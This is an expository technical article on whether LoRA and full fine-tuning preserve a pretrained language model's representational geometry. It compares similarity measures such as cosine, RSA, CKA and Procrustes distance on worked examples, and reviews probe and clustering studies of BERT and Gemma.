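# Does fine-tuning leave a pretrained model's representational geometry intact? Evidence from LoRA and full fine-tuning

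## Fine-tuning, LoRA and what "geometry" means inside a network

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned from general data. In the earlier stage, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples, such as worked mathematics or refusals of harmful requests, to fit it to a task or a style of answering. Both stages adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.

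Researchers usually build a tool for reading a network's internal states using one particular model. If fine-tuning preserves how those states are arranged, the tool should also work on the model's fine-tuned versions. If it doesn't, the readings may be wrong with no outward sign of it. Researchers disagree about which happens, partly because "the geometry is intact" can mean at least four different things.

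### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, called an activation or hidden state. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, has 26 layers, and each activation is a list of 1,152 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 1,152-dimensional space. Running a thousand sentences through the network produces a cloud of these points at each layer. The distances, angles and directions within that cloud are the layer's representational geometry.

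Successive layers are tied together by addition. With normalisation steps left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions, and MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The vector h′_ℓ is the activation after attention has added its output. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, and the running total is called the residual stream. A change to the stream in an early layer is therefore passed on to every later layer.

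No operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would not change what the network computes. Researchers therefore look for meaning more in directions than in single coordinates.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. The starting model is the model before fine-tuning, which may be purely pretrained or may already have had some instruction training. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning produces a complete new set of weights for each task. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, that means a checkpoint of about 350 gigabytes per task.

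Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a cheaper route. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number that the developer picks. The constant α sets the scale of the correction. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the network at step zero is exactly the starting model. (Zeros in both would leave the training signal for both at zero, and nothing would ever move.)

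A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and full fine-tuning may change all of them. At rank 8, B and A hold 4096 × 8 numbers each, or 65,536 together, which is one trainable number for every 256 in the full matrix. When Hu and colleagues adapted only two of GPT-3's four kinds of attention matrix at rank 4, the checkpoint shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They had hypothesized that the change a model needs to adapt has a low "intrinsic rank", meaning that a few directions are enough to express it.

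LoRA can change a model's internal representations even though it freezes the pretrained weights. For an input x, the adapted matrix returns W₀x + (α/r)BAx. The frozen term W₀x stays the same for a given x, but the sum does not. A low rank limits the directions the correction can use, because the correction depends only on the part of x in the span of A's r rows, and its output lies in the span of B's r columns. It does not limit the size of the correction. In later layers, x itself has already changed. Developers can also add (α/r)BA to W₀ after training, which produces an ordinary weight matrix in which any entry may differ from the original.

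### Probes, singular values and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property of the input, such as its sentiment or a word's part of speech, from frozen activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. High accuracy on new examples shows that the property is decodable. Barez and colleagues caution that a flexible enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise, so careful studies also train one on randomly assigned labels and compare the scores. They also caution that a property can be perfectly decodable even if no later computation uses it.

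The singular value decomposition factors any matrix M, such as a layer's weight matrix, as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, and the columns of U are a matching set of perpendicular output directions. Both are called singular vectors. M maps a vector of length one along the i-th input direction to a vector of length σᵢ along the i-th output direction, where σᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of Σ and is called a singular value. The leading singular vectors are those with the largest singular values. Researchers can use the decomposition to check whether fine-tuning has rotated the directions along which a layer acts or only changed how strongly it acts along each.

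According to the superposition hypothesis, which is still unconfirmed for large language models, a network represents more distinct features than its activations have coordinates, so the features overlap and a single coordinate responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to separate these features. An SAE converts an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, z = σ(W_in h + b_in), nearly all of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds h as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary, weighted by z. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many entries at once. Each dictionary direction is a feature, and researchers name features by looking at the text that activates them. The public SAEs for Gemma 3 1B have dictionaries of up to 262,144 features for activations of 1,152 numbers. A readable feature isn't necessarily one that the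 network uses, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features SAEs extract may be non-causal or illusory.

### Four senses of "intact"

At a given layer, let h(x) be the starting model's activation for an input x and g(x) the fine-tuned model's activation for the same input. "Fine-tuning left the geometry intact" could mean any of the following.

- Preserved in place: g(x) is nearly the same vector as h(x). Old probes and old dictionaries work without adjustment.
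- Preserved in shape: g(x) is nearly c·Q·h(x), with one rotation Q and one scale factor c for all inputs. The inputs keep their arrangement relative to one another, though the whole cloud may have turned or grown.
- Preserved information: a newly fitted probe can still read the property of interest from g(x).
- Preserved use: the same components of the network still do the same work in producing the output.

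When preservation is exact, the sense in the first bullet implies the second, and the second implies the third. Preservation in place is the special case of preservation in shape with no rotation and c equal to 1. Preservation in shape, in turn, preserves whatever a linear probe could read. If the old probe computed w·h(x), a new probe with weights Qw/c returns exactly the same number when applied to the rotated and rescaled activation.

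Neither implication holds in reverse. Rotating the whole cloud by 90 degrees preserves its shape, but the old probe now points in a direction that may be unrelated to its property. Stretching the cloud a hundredfold along one axis is reversible, so a refitted linear probe can still recover everything it could before, but inputs that were close neighbours may now lie far apart.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove more generally that two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about any task that can be computed from that input. Agreement on a single task guarantees much less, because the representations may be missing different details that the task did not need. They also show that the comparison depends on the probe, since two representations that differ under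 a restricted probe may be equivalent under a more flexible one. A claim that information survived is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the property and the kind of probe.

Real measurements are never exact, which makes these implications less reliable. Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, examine the Procrustes distance, roughly the mismatch that remains after the best possible rotation. A small distance guarantees that the best linear readouts of the two representations are close. But close readouts guarantee a small distance only when the representations vary along few directions. A large measured change in shape is therefore weaker evidence of lost information than it looks.

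Whether a network still uses its representations in the same way is a separate question from how much of their geometry is preserved. Fine-tuning could leave one layer's activations unchanged but alter later layers, so that the same vector leads to a different answer. Conversely, in the rotated network described earlier, every component does the same job as before even though every activation has moved.

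None of the four senses describes the weights. Weights can be compared without input data, but the rotated network has different weights throughout and identical outputs. Task scores can't replace a measurement of geometry either. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-base, an older text-classification model, with both methods until the scores on six tasks were equivalent, and still found that the weight matrices differed in structure. The LoRA versions contained strong singular vectors unlike any in the original model, which the researchers call intruder dimensions.

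### The case for persistence, premise by premise

There is a natural argument for expecting the old geometry to survive, and it has four premises:

1. The fine-tuning update is small relative to the weights.
2. A small change in the weights moves the activations only a little.
3. Activations that move little keep their features.
4. Kept features mean kept function.

I find no step here absurd, but each can fail while the others hold.

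There is good evidence that the update is small. In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the singular values of the update with those of the pretrained matrix across language and vision models. The smaller the update's values were relative to the pretrained ones, the less the leading singular vectors turned. In most cases they turned very little, but in some the update was about as strong as the original matrix along its leading direction. The researchers also put the pretrained singular vectors back into the fine-tuned weights of BERT, another older language model, while keeping the new singular values. Performance hardly changed, whereas using random vectors instead damaged it badly.

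Whether an update counts as "small" also depends on how its size is measured. Let F be the overall size of an update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The largest singular value of a rank-8 update must be at least F/√8, about 0.35F. For an update that spreads over all 4,096 directions of the matrix, it can be as low as F/64, about 0.016F. Two updates of equal overall size can thus differ more than twentyfold in their effect along their strongest direction, which is one reason not to assume that results from full fine-tuning hold for LoRA.

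A small weight update can still change activations substantially. For a single matrix with update ΔW, the shift in the output for an input x is at most the largest singular value of ΔW times the length of x. But the shift matters relative to the original output W₀x, and where W₀ acts weakly on x, even a modest shift can be larger than W₀x. The shifted output then becomes part of the next layer's input, and shifts from many layers may cancel or accumulate. Measuring the overall change therefore requires running inputs through both the original and fine-tuned models.

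Fine-tuning can change a model's features even when its activations stay similar. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) applied full fine-tuning to four separate copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, an instruction-tuned model. One copy was trained on 2,000 examples from MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. At layer 22, the average cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning was 0.960 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). When Chopra passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) built for the starting model, the similarity between the resulting feature lists was only 0.557.

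The two figures are compatible. A cosine of 0.96 is an angle of about 16 degrees, which leaves a perpendicular component of about 28 per cent of the vector's length. SAE features also have thresholds, so a slight movement can switch a feature fully on or off. Chopra interprets the drop as a genuine shift in the representation because the SAE was frozen. That seems too quick. Freezing the SAE rules out changes in the dictionary, but a dictionary fitted to the old activations may simply fit the new ones badly. The result does show that a high activation cosine does not guarantee the same feature readings from an old dictionary.

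The last premise, about function, fails because a feature can be decodable from the activations without being used. It may remain there after later layers have stopped drawing on it. A better test is to remove the feature's direction from the activation, or transplant it from another input, and see whether the output changes. Even then, a null result is ambiguous because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues also describe cases from pretraining in which an algorithm persists while the components that carry it out change, so a stable skill does not prove that the mechanism behind it is unchanged.

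The conclusion can still hold when a premise fails, because the premises are sufficient for persistence but not necessary. In the exceptional cases that Yu and colleagues found, the update was large, but the leading singular vectors stayed put because the update was aligned with them.

### Endpoints and trajectories

Most of these questions can be studied in two ways. An endpoint study compares only the starting model and the final one. A trajectory study measures several checkpoints from a single run, as Chopra did by pausing every 400 training examples. On MultiNLI at layer 22, the similarity of the feature lists was 0.740 after the first 400 examples, then 0.678, 0.637, 0.602 and finally 0.557. More than half of the total fall happened in the first fifth of training, and similarity was still falling at the end. An endpoint study would have produced only the final figure, which could also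 have resulted from a steady drift or from a sharp early break followed by partial recovery.

A trajectory study can compare each checkpoint with the previous checkpoint or with the starting model. Similarity to the previous checkpoint can stay high throughout a run that ends far from where it began. For example, ten rotations of five degrees in the same plane and direction add up to fifty degrees. Similarity to the starting model captures the accumulated change, but cannot by itself show whether the network is still changing, because activations can keep changing while their distance from the start stays constant.

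## How change in representations is measured, and what each measure misses

To compare a fine-tuned model with its starting model, researchers run the same inputs through both and record the activations at the same layer. This gives two matrices, X for the starting model and Y for the fine-tuned one, each with one row per input (or per token) and one column per coordinate. Most studies reduce the pair to a single number, using cosine similarity, representational similarity analysis, centred kernel alignment (CKA) or Procrustes distance. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two matrices, because each is insensitive to different kinds of change.

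A small example makes the differences easy to calculate. Suppose a layer has only two coordinates, and four film reviews produce the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The second coordinate carries a label: it is positive for favourable reviews and negative for unfavourable ones. The first coordinate reflects something unrelated, such as the length of the review, and accounts for 99 per cent of the variance. A probe that reads the sign of the second coordinate classifies all four reviews correctly. Now let fine-tuning do one of three things:

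- turn every vector by 90 degrees, so that (10, 1) becomes (−1, 10);
- delete the label by setting the second coordinate to zero;
- stretch the second coordinate twentyfold, so that (10, 1) becomes (10, 20).

Rotating the representations moves every vector but loses no information. The deletion removes the information needed to recover the label, while the stretch makes the label easier to decode, even with a probe trained before the change.

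### Cosine similarity

For one input with activation x before fine-tuning and y after it, cosine similarity is

cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|)

Studies usually average this measure over many tokens. Of the four measures, it comes closest to testing whether the geometry is preserved in place, since any rotation of the cloud lowers it. In the example, it is 0 after the turn, 0.995 after the deletion and 0.53 after the stretch.

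An activation can move by a substantial fraction of its length even when its cosine with the original is close to 1. If the activations before and after fine-tuning, x and y, have the same length ℓ and cosine c, then |y − x|² = 2ℓ² − 2ℓ²c, so the activation has moved by √(2 − 2c) times its length. The cosine of 0.96 that Chopra measured corresponds to a displacement of 28 per cent, and a cosine of 0.996 corresponds to 9 per cent. The displacement falls to 1 per cent only when the cosine reaches 0.99995.

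Cosine also does not measure length. If an activation doubles in length, its cosine with the original is still 1, but a probe or SAE with a fixed threshold may now give a different output. Averaging can also hide a few large changes. For example, a mean of 0.96 would also result if the activations for 96 per cent of tokens did not change and those for the other 4 per cent rotated by 90 degrees.

The cosine is even less informative when all activations share a large component. If each of the four points has a third coordinate of 100 and fine-tuning rotates only the first two coordinates by 90 degrees, the cosine is 10,000/10,101, or 0.99, whereas without the third coordinate it was 0. After a rotation of 180 degrees it is still 0.98, even though the old probe gets every label wrong. Subtracting each model's mean activation before computing the cosine removes the shared coordinate and restores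 the values 0 and −1. A study that reports only the raw cosine doesn't show how much of it comes from what the inputs have in common.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares the relations between inputs instead of the vectors themselves. For every pair of inputs i and j, researchers compute a distance d_ij in each model and correlate the two lists:

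RSA = corr(d_ij(X), d_ij(Y)), over all pairs i < j

When representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses straight-line distances, its score stays the same if the whole set of representations rotates, reflects, shifts or scales uniformly. RSA therefore measures how well fine-tuning preserves the set's shape.

The four points have six pairwise distances: 2, 2, 20, 20, 20.1 and 20.1. The turn doesn't change them, so RSA is 1. Deleting the label changes them to 0, 0, 20, 20, 20 and 20, yet the correlation is still 0.99999. Stretching the label makes it clearer, but changes the distances to 40, 40, 20, 20, 44.7 and 44.7, and the correlation drops to −0.33. Some studies correlate the ranks of the distances instead, which would give 0.87 for deleting the label and 0.50 for stretching it. Two RSA scores are comparable only if the researchers made the same choices in computing them.

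### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare networks. Its linear version has become the most common measure in this literature. After subtracting each column's mean, one computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent description is closer to RSA. XXᵀ is a table of the dot products between all pairs of inputs in the starting model, YYᵀ is the same table for the fine-tuned model, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables when one reads each as a long vector. It runs from 0 to 1, and equals 1 only if the two clouds have the same shape up to rotation, reflection and uniform scale. Subtracting the column means also removes any component that all inputs share.

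For the stretched points, XᵀX has 400 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 400 and 1,600, and YᵀX has 400 and 80. All other entries are zero. So

CKA = (400² + 80²) / (√(400² + 4²) × √(400² + 1,600²)) ≈ 0.25

After the deletion the same calculation gives 400/400.02, or 0.99995.

This happens because CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA as a comparison of the main directions of variation in the two clouds, weighting each pair of directions by the product of their variances. A direction that fine-tuning has not moved is therefore weighted by its variance squared. The label has a hundredth of the variance of the first coordinate, so it gets a ten-thousandth of the weight.

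CKA shows the same weakness on real language models. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, took the last layer of BERT and deleted its principal components (the directions of variation), starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97 per cent of the components before the CKA difference from the original layer exceeded the difference between copies of BERT pretrained with different random seeds. By then the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80 per cent to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

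Older measures based on canonical correlation are unaffected by stretching, so they would avoid the misleading 0.25. Kornblith and colleagues argue against this property. They prove that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map cannot tell representations apart when the layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs and the inputs' activations are linearly independent. Fine-tuning studies are often in this position. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026), for example, used 290 inputs on models that include BERT-base, whose layers have 768 coordinates.

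CKA was also far better at matching corresponding layers across networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with the same architecture from different random starts, then searched for the layer in one network most similar to each layer in another. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.1 per cent for the best variant of canonical correlation. On transformers, though, all the measures they tried passed this test.

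### Procrustes distance

To compute the Procrustes distance, researchers centre both matrices, scale each so that its squared entries add up to 1, find the rotation or reflection R that brings Y closest to X, and measure what mismatch is left:

d(X, Y) = min over R of ‖X − YR‖ = √(2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*)

Here ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. The distance ranges from 0, for identical shapes, to √2, or about 1.41. Billa reports this distance, while Ding and colleagues report its square, which ranges from 0 to 2, so one paper's figures need converting before they can be compared with the other's.

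Like CKA, Procrustes distance measures how well shape is preserved, but it gives small directions more weight. A direction that fine-tuning has not moved counts by its variance instead of its variance squared, which raises the label direction's share from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent. Deleting that direction gives a distance of 0.10, which is small but not negligible. In the BERT experiment, Procrustes distance exceeded the seed yardstick after about 85 per cent of the components had been deleted, by which point probe accuracy had dropped from 80 to 70 per cent.

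A measure can also be too sensitive. Ding and colleagues tried a weighted form of canonical correlation, which crossed its threshold at about 55 per cent. Under this measure, however, the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in their random seed were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. A measure this sensitive to the seed cannot isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

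The table collects the values for the four points and adds two probes for comparison.

| Measure | 90° turn | Label deleted | Label stretched | Unaffected by | Sense of "intact" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0.995 | 0.53 | changes in a vector's length | in place, apart from length |
| RSA (straight-line distances) | 1 | 0.99999 | −0.33 | rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | in shape |
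| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.25 | rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | in shape |
| Procrustes distance (0 = same shape) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.97 | rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | in shape |
| Accuracy of the old label probe | 50% | 50% | 100% | changes that keep the sign of the second coordinate | in place, for one property |
| Accuracy of a new linear probe | 100% | 50% | 100% | any invertible linear map | information, for one property |

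No row in the table measures preserved use, which requires intervening on the network as it runs. The easiest improvement is to report a probe alongside a shape score. Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues do this for networks trained on protein sequences in *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026). At every layer, they compute CKA between the pretrained and fine-tuned models and check how well an input's ten nearest neighbours predict its label.

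### Changing the score without changing the function

The stretched label is not a contrived exception. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that moving part of a cloud far enough in any one direction can drive CKA down to a small limit:

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (|mean of the unmoved points|² / mean squared length) × √D

In this expression, ρ is the fraction of points that do not move, and D is the participation ratio (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the cloud's main directions. D measures how many directions the cloud effectively occupies. If the two favourable reviews move ever further up the second coordinate, ρ is one half, the unmoved points have mean (0, −1), the mean squared length is 101 and √D is 1.01, so CKA tends to 0.01. The old probe still classifies every review correctly, however far the two points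 move.

Davari and colleagues then tried this on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images and moved a subset of them in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA fell to almost 0, while a single linear classifier remained over 90 per cent accurate on both the original and the altered activations. Moving the activations of just one image had the same effect, but they had to be moved much further.

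The researchers could also train a network to produce almost any CKA values they liked, by adding a target pattern of CKA between layers to the training objective, along with a term that kept the outputs close to the original ones. The original network was 85.9 per cent accurate. Accuracy was 85.5 per cent after training to maximise CKA between all layers, and 85.4 per cent after training to minimise it. The objective did not specify how the representations should change, but a plot of the last hidden layer of one such network showed that part of one class had moved far away from everything else, much as in the theorem.

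These experiments show what is possible when small image networks are deliberately manipulated. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never encounter such transformations, and ordinary fine-tuning has no loss term that rewards a particular CKA. A low CKA after fine-tuning is still good evidence that something about the arrangement of activations changed, but it doesn't show whether the whole cloud was rearranged or a few points moved away from it. These two changes would have very different consequences for an interpretability tool. Plotting the activations, or recomputing CKA without the most extreme inputs, would help distinguish them.

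### Whether similarity scores predict function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, give a more general reason why a score of shape cannot stand in for function. They study a network with two linear layers, ŷ = W₂W₁x. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q, not just a rotation as in the earlier example, leaves every output the same if W₂ is multiplied by the inverse of Q. The twentyfold stretch is an example if the next layer divides the second coordinate by 20. In one demonstration, they chose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant and still solved the task perfectly. Conversely, changing W₂ alone can change the outputs while leaving the hidden activations the same.

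This freedom shrinks under some conditions. The solutions to a task with the smallest total weights all have the same pairwise similarities, which the training data determine. Requiring resistance to noise in the weights, but not in the inputs, also forces the network towards task-specific representations. The proofs cover two-layer linear networks, and the researchers found the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear ones. Because the proofs describe the set of possible solutions and not the path that training takes, they don't show how much of this freedom fine-tuning uses when it starts from a pretrained model.

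How often similarity scores fail to match differences in function has to be determined empirically, and the answer depends on how function is defined. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed around this difficulty. Some of its tests check whether a similarity score tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Others use networks that should differ by construction, for instance because some were trained on data in which an artificial cue revealed the answer. The benchmark covers 24 measures and includes fine-tuned language models. Because the two kinds of test check different things, a measure can do well on one and badly on the other.

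Almudévar and Ortega tested the link between representational similarity and function on 58 trained image models and 12,459 pairs of layers. They measured function by stitching, which means training a simple map from one network's activations to another's, feeding the result into the second network's remaining layers, and checking how much accuracy remains. As the similarity of two representations approached 1, the probability that stitching kept more than 95 per cent of the accuracy also approached 1. Many pairs with low similarity also stitched well. Stitching often worked in only one direction, so a single successful map does not show that two representations are equivalent.

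This seems to conflict with the deleted label, where CKA was 0.99995 even though the information was gone. The likely explanation is that Almudévar and Ortega tested categories the networks had learned to separate, and training tends to give such categories a large share of the variance. For example, in the last hidden layer of Kornblith and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, two networks shared about ten directions, the same as the number of classes. A high score is therefore decent evidence that the information needed for a model's main task is preserved, but much weaker evidence about a property encoded in a direction with little variance. Many properties that interpretability researchers look for could be of that kind. The stitching experiments also included no transformers.

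There is less direct evidence on fine-tuned text models. In the unreviewed manuscript *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) fine-tuned the search model E5 with LoRA in two ways on the same text. The version trained to match queries with passages had a CKA of 0.884 with the starting model and lost 2.1 percentage points of search quality. The version trained to fill in masked words had a CKA of 0.807 and lost 10.2 points. The more damaged model had therefore also changed more, although Tonmoy presents the two results as the same amount of geometric change with different effects. Across his five substantially altered versions of E5, search quality on this test falls almost in step with CKA.

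Two of his other comparisons are more persuasive. Adding random noise to E5's weights gave a CKA of 0.880, almost the same as the query-matching model's, but on a second search test the noisy model lost 6.6 points and the query-matching model only 1.4. He also fine-tuned BERT, which is not a search model. Masked-word training preserved 84 per cent of each input's nearest neighbours and improved search by 1.2 points. Query matching preserved only 32 per cent but improved search by 16 points, so a large change in geometry can be the improvement the developer wanted.

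### Baselines for a claim of stability

A report that "CKA stayed at 0.95" means little without scores from other conditions to compare it with. Having too few inputs can inflate any CKA score. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with n inputs and p independent coordinates, the expected linear CKA is about p/(n + p). With 768 coordinates, that is 0.73 for 290 inputs and 0.07 for 10,000. Real activations have fewer effective dimensions, so their chance level is lower. In the general derivation in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the chance level of CKA grows with a layer's effective dimension, while a debiased version of CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer. Layers can therefore differ in ordinary CKA only because their effective dimensions differ. For image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA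 stabilised at about 10,000 inputs.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a correction that works for any similarity score. It repeatedly shuffles the rows of Y, so that they no longer correspond to the rows of X, and recomputes the score each time. If s is the original score and τ is a high quantile of the shuffled scores, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if that is negative. For example, an s of 0.90 and a τ of 0.70 give 0.67. A model and its fine-tuned copy would score above chance even after a great deal of change, so a positive corrected score is weak evidence that the geometry is intact.

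An untrained network with the same architecture is a more demanding comparison, because it shows how much similarity comes from the inputs and the architecture alone. Davari and colleagues found relatively high CKA in the early layers between a trained image network and a randomly initialised one, although their filters looked nothing alike. But Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks were much less similar to untrained networks than to each other. The baseline evidently varies, so researchers need to measure it for each model and layer they study. If an untrained network already scores 0.9 at an early layer, a score of 0.95 after fine-tuning is weak evidence that anything from pretraining survived there.

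A second fine-tuning run, with the same data and a different random seed, separates the effect of the task from chance variation between runs. Suppose each run moves an activation a distance r from its starting point. The two fine-tuned activations end up 1.41r apart if the runs move it in unrelated directions, and close together if the task determines the direction. Copies of a model pretrained from different seeds, which Ding and colleagues used, are too lenient a standard for this purpose. Two such copies never shared trained weights, so a fine-tuned model could change substantially and still be closer to its starting model than the copies are to each other.

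The last baseline is a random change to the weights of the same size as the fine-tuning update. Tonmoy built one by replacing each trained LoRA update in the query-matching model with a random rank-4 matrix of equal overall size. CKA to the starting model was 0.9998 with the random matrices and 0.884 with the trained update, a drop several hundred times as large. Since the size of the change doesn't explain this difference, the drop has to come from the particular directions that training selected.

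## How the arrangement of data points changes during fine-tuning

The view that fine-tuning leaves most of a pretrained model's structure in place comes largely from two studies of BERT that both reached this conclusion. In both, the researchers let fine-tuning change every weight and mainly measured preservation in shape, meaning how tokens lie relative to one another. Later work on large language models partly supports this view, but the BERT measurements support a narrower conclusion than people often draw from them.

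### Probe scores and layer similarity in BERT

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT-base on three tasks: MultiNLI, SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage) and dependency parsing (identifying which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others). They froze each fine-tuned network and trained new probes to read eight linguistic properties from its activations. The table gives BERT-base's F1 score (out of 100) on each property and the difference from it for the other networks.

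| Property | BERT-base | After MultiNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −13.61 |
| Type of phrase | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −12.88 |
| Grammatical dependency | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 | −18.19 |
| Named entity | 96.19 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 | −9.97 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −15.04 |
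| Coreference (same person or thing) | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 | −6.15 |
| Proto-role (such as acting on purpose) | 84.61 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 | −12.21 |
| Relation between entities | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −40.53 |

Of the 24 changes, 21 are drops. Ten of the drops are between 0.5 and 2 points, and four are larger. Merchant and colleagues call the effects comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which is ±0.7. This slightly understates the effects, since 11 of the 24 changes exceed 0.7, and the loss on semantic roles after SQuAD is four times that variation.

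The untrained network is a better comparison because the gap between its score and the pretrained network's shows how much pretraining contributed. The largest losses are about a fifth of that contribution (1.22 of 6.15 points for coreference after fine-tuning on parsing, and 2.90 of 15.04 for semantic roles after fine-tuning on SQuAD), and most losses are much smaller. Fine-tuning therefore largely preserved the information about these eight properties, with some small but probably real losses.

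The researchers also measured the arrangement of data points at each layer using representational similarity analysis (RSA), with cosine similarities instead of distances, on 5,000 random tokens from Wikipedia sentences. They pretrained BERT from scratch three times and averaged the results so that they would not depend on a single pretraining run.

The amount of change differed considerably between tasks. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, the correlation was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to its starting model through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5, although pretrained BERT already represents a lot of syntax. Syntax also became easier to read from the parsing model's activations from layer 5 onwards, so much of the change in shape seems to have made syntax clearer, as in the earlier example of the stretched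 label.

A large measured change in a model's representations may not have been necessary for the task. When Merchant and colleagues froze the lower layers and fine-tuned only the rest, accuracy on MultiNLI held up unless they also froze the last two layers. Performance on SQuAD dropped noticeably when three or fewer layers were left trainable, and parsing performance dropped with fewer layers frozen than that. Developers can therefore often keep the early layers' geometry exactly as it was by freezing those layers, with little loss in performance.

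The amount of change in the geometry also depended on the text. Both the MultiNLI and SQuAD models had moved much further from the starting model on examples from their own fine-tuning domain than on Wikipedia sentences, which resemble BERT's pretraining data. The 0.84 for MultiNLI was measured on Wikipedia sentences, where one would expect the least change. Someone who wants to use a probe trained on the pretrained model on a fine-tuned one will often care most about text from the fine-tuning domain.

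### Label clusters during training

Merchant and colleagues compared only the start and end of fine-tuning. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) also reports measurements taken during fine-tuning. It covers five BERT models with 2 to 12 layers and five labelling tasks: parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, two ways of classifying preposition meanings, and question types.

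Their main tool, DirectProbe, describes the geometry of labelled points without training a classifier on them. It works as follows:

1. It groups points with the same label into clusters, such that the convex hulls of different clusters do not overlap. (A convex hull is the smallest convex shape around a set of points, like a rubber band around pins.)
2. It counts the clusters. If there is exactly one per label, a linear classifier can separate the labels. If some labels need several clusters, the boundary has to bend.
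3. It measures the distance between two clusters as the width of the widest empty corridor between them.
4. With one cluster per label, n labels give n(n−1)/2 distances. The correlation between two such lists is the "spatial similarity" of two representations.

The largest change was in BERT-tiny, the two-layer model. Before fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, the tokens in its last layer formed 3,936 clusters. Afterwards they formed 20, for 17 labels, so the labels were still not quite linearly separable. Fine-tuning made the labels much simpler to separate but added little information about them, since the accuracy of a newly trained probe rose only from 90.8 to 91.7 per cent. The probe was a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries, so it could already classify most tokens correctly when they were split into thousands of clusters.

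In BERT-base, the labels of four of the five tasks were linearly separable before fine-tuning, so the network could have solved those tasks without moving them. Fine-tuning still pushed the labels apart. Every label's cluster ended up further from its nearest neighbour, although some distances shrank temporarily during training. The clusters moved in different directions and by different amounts, so the arrangement did not expand uniformly and, by a strict standard, its shape was not preserved.

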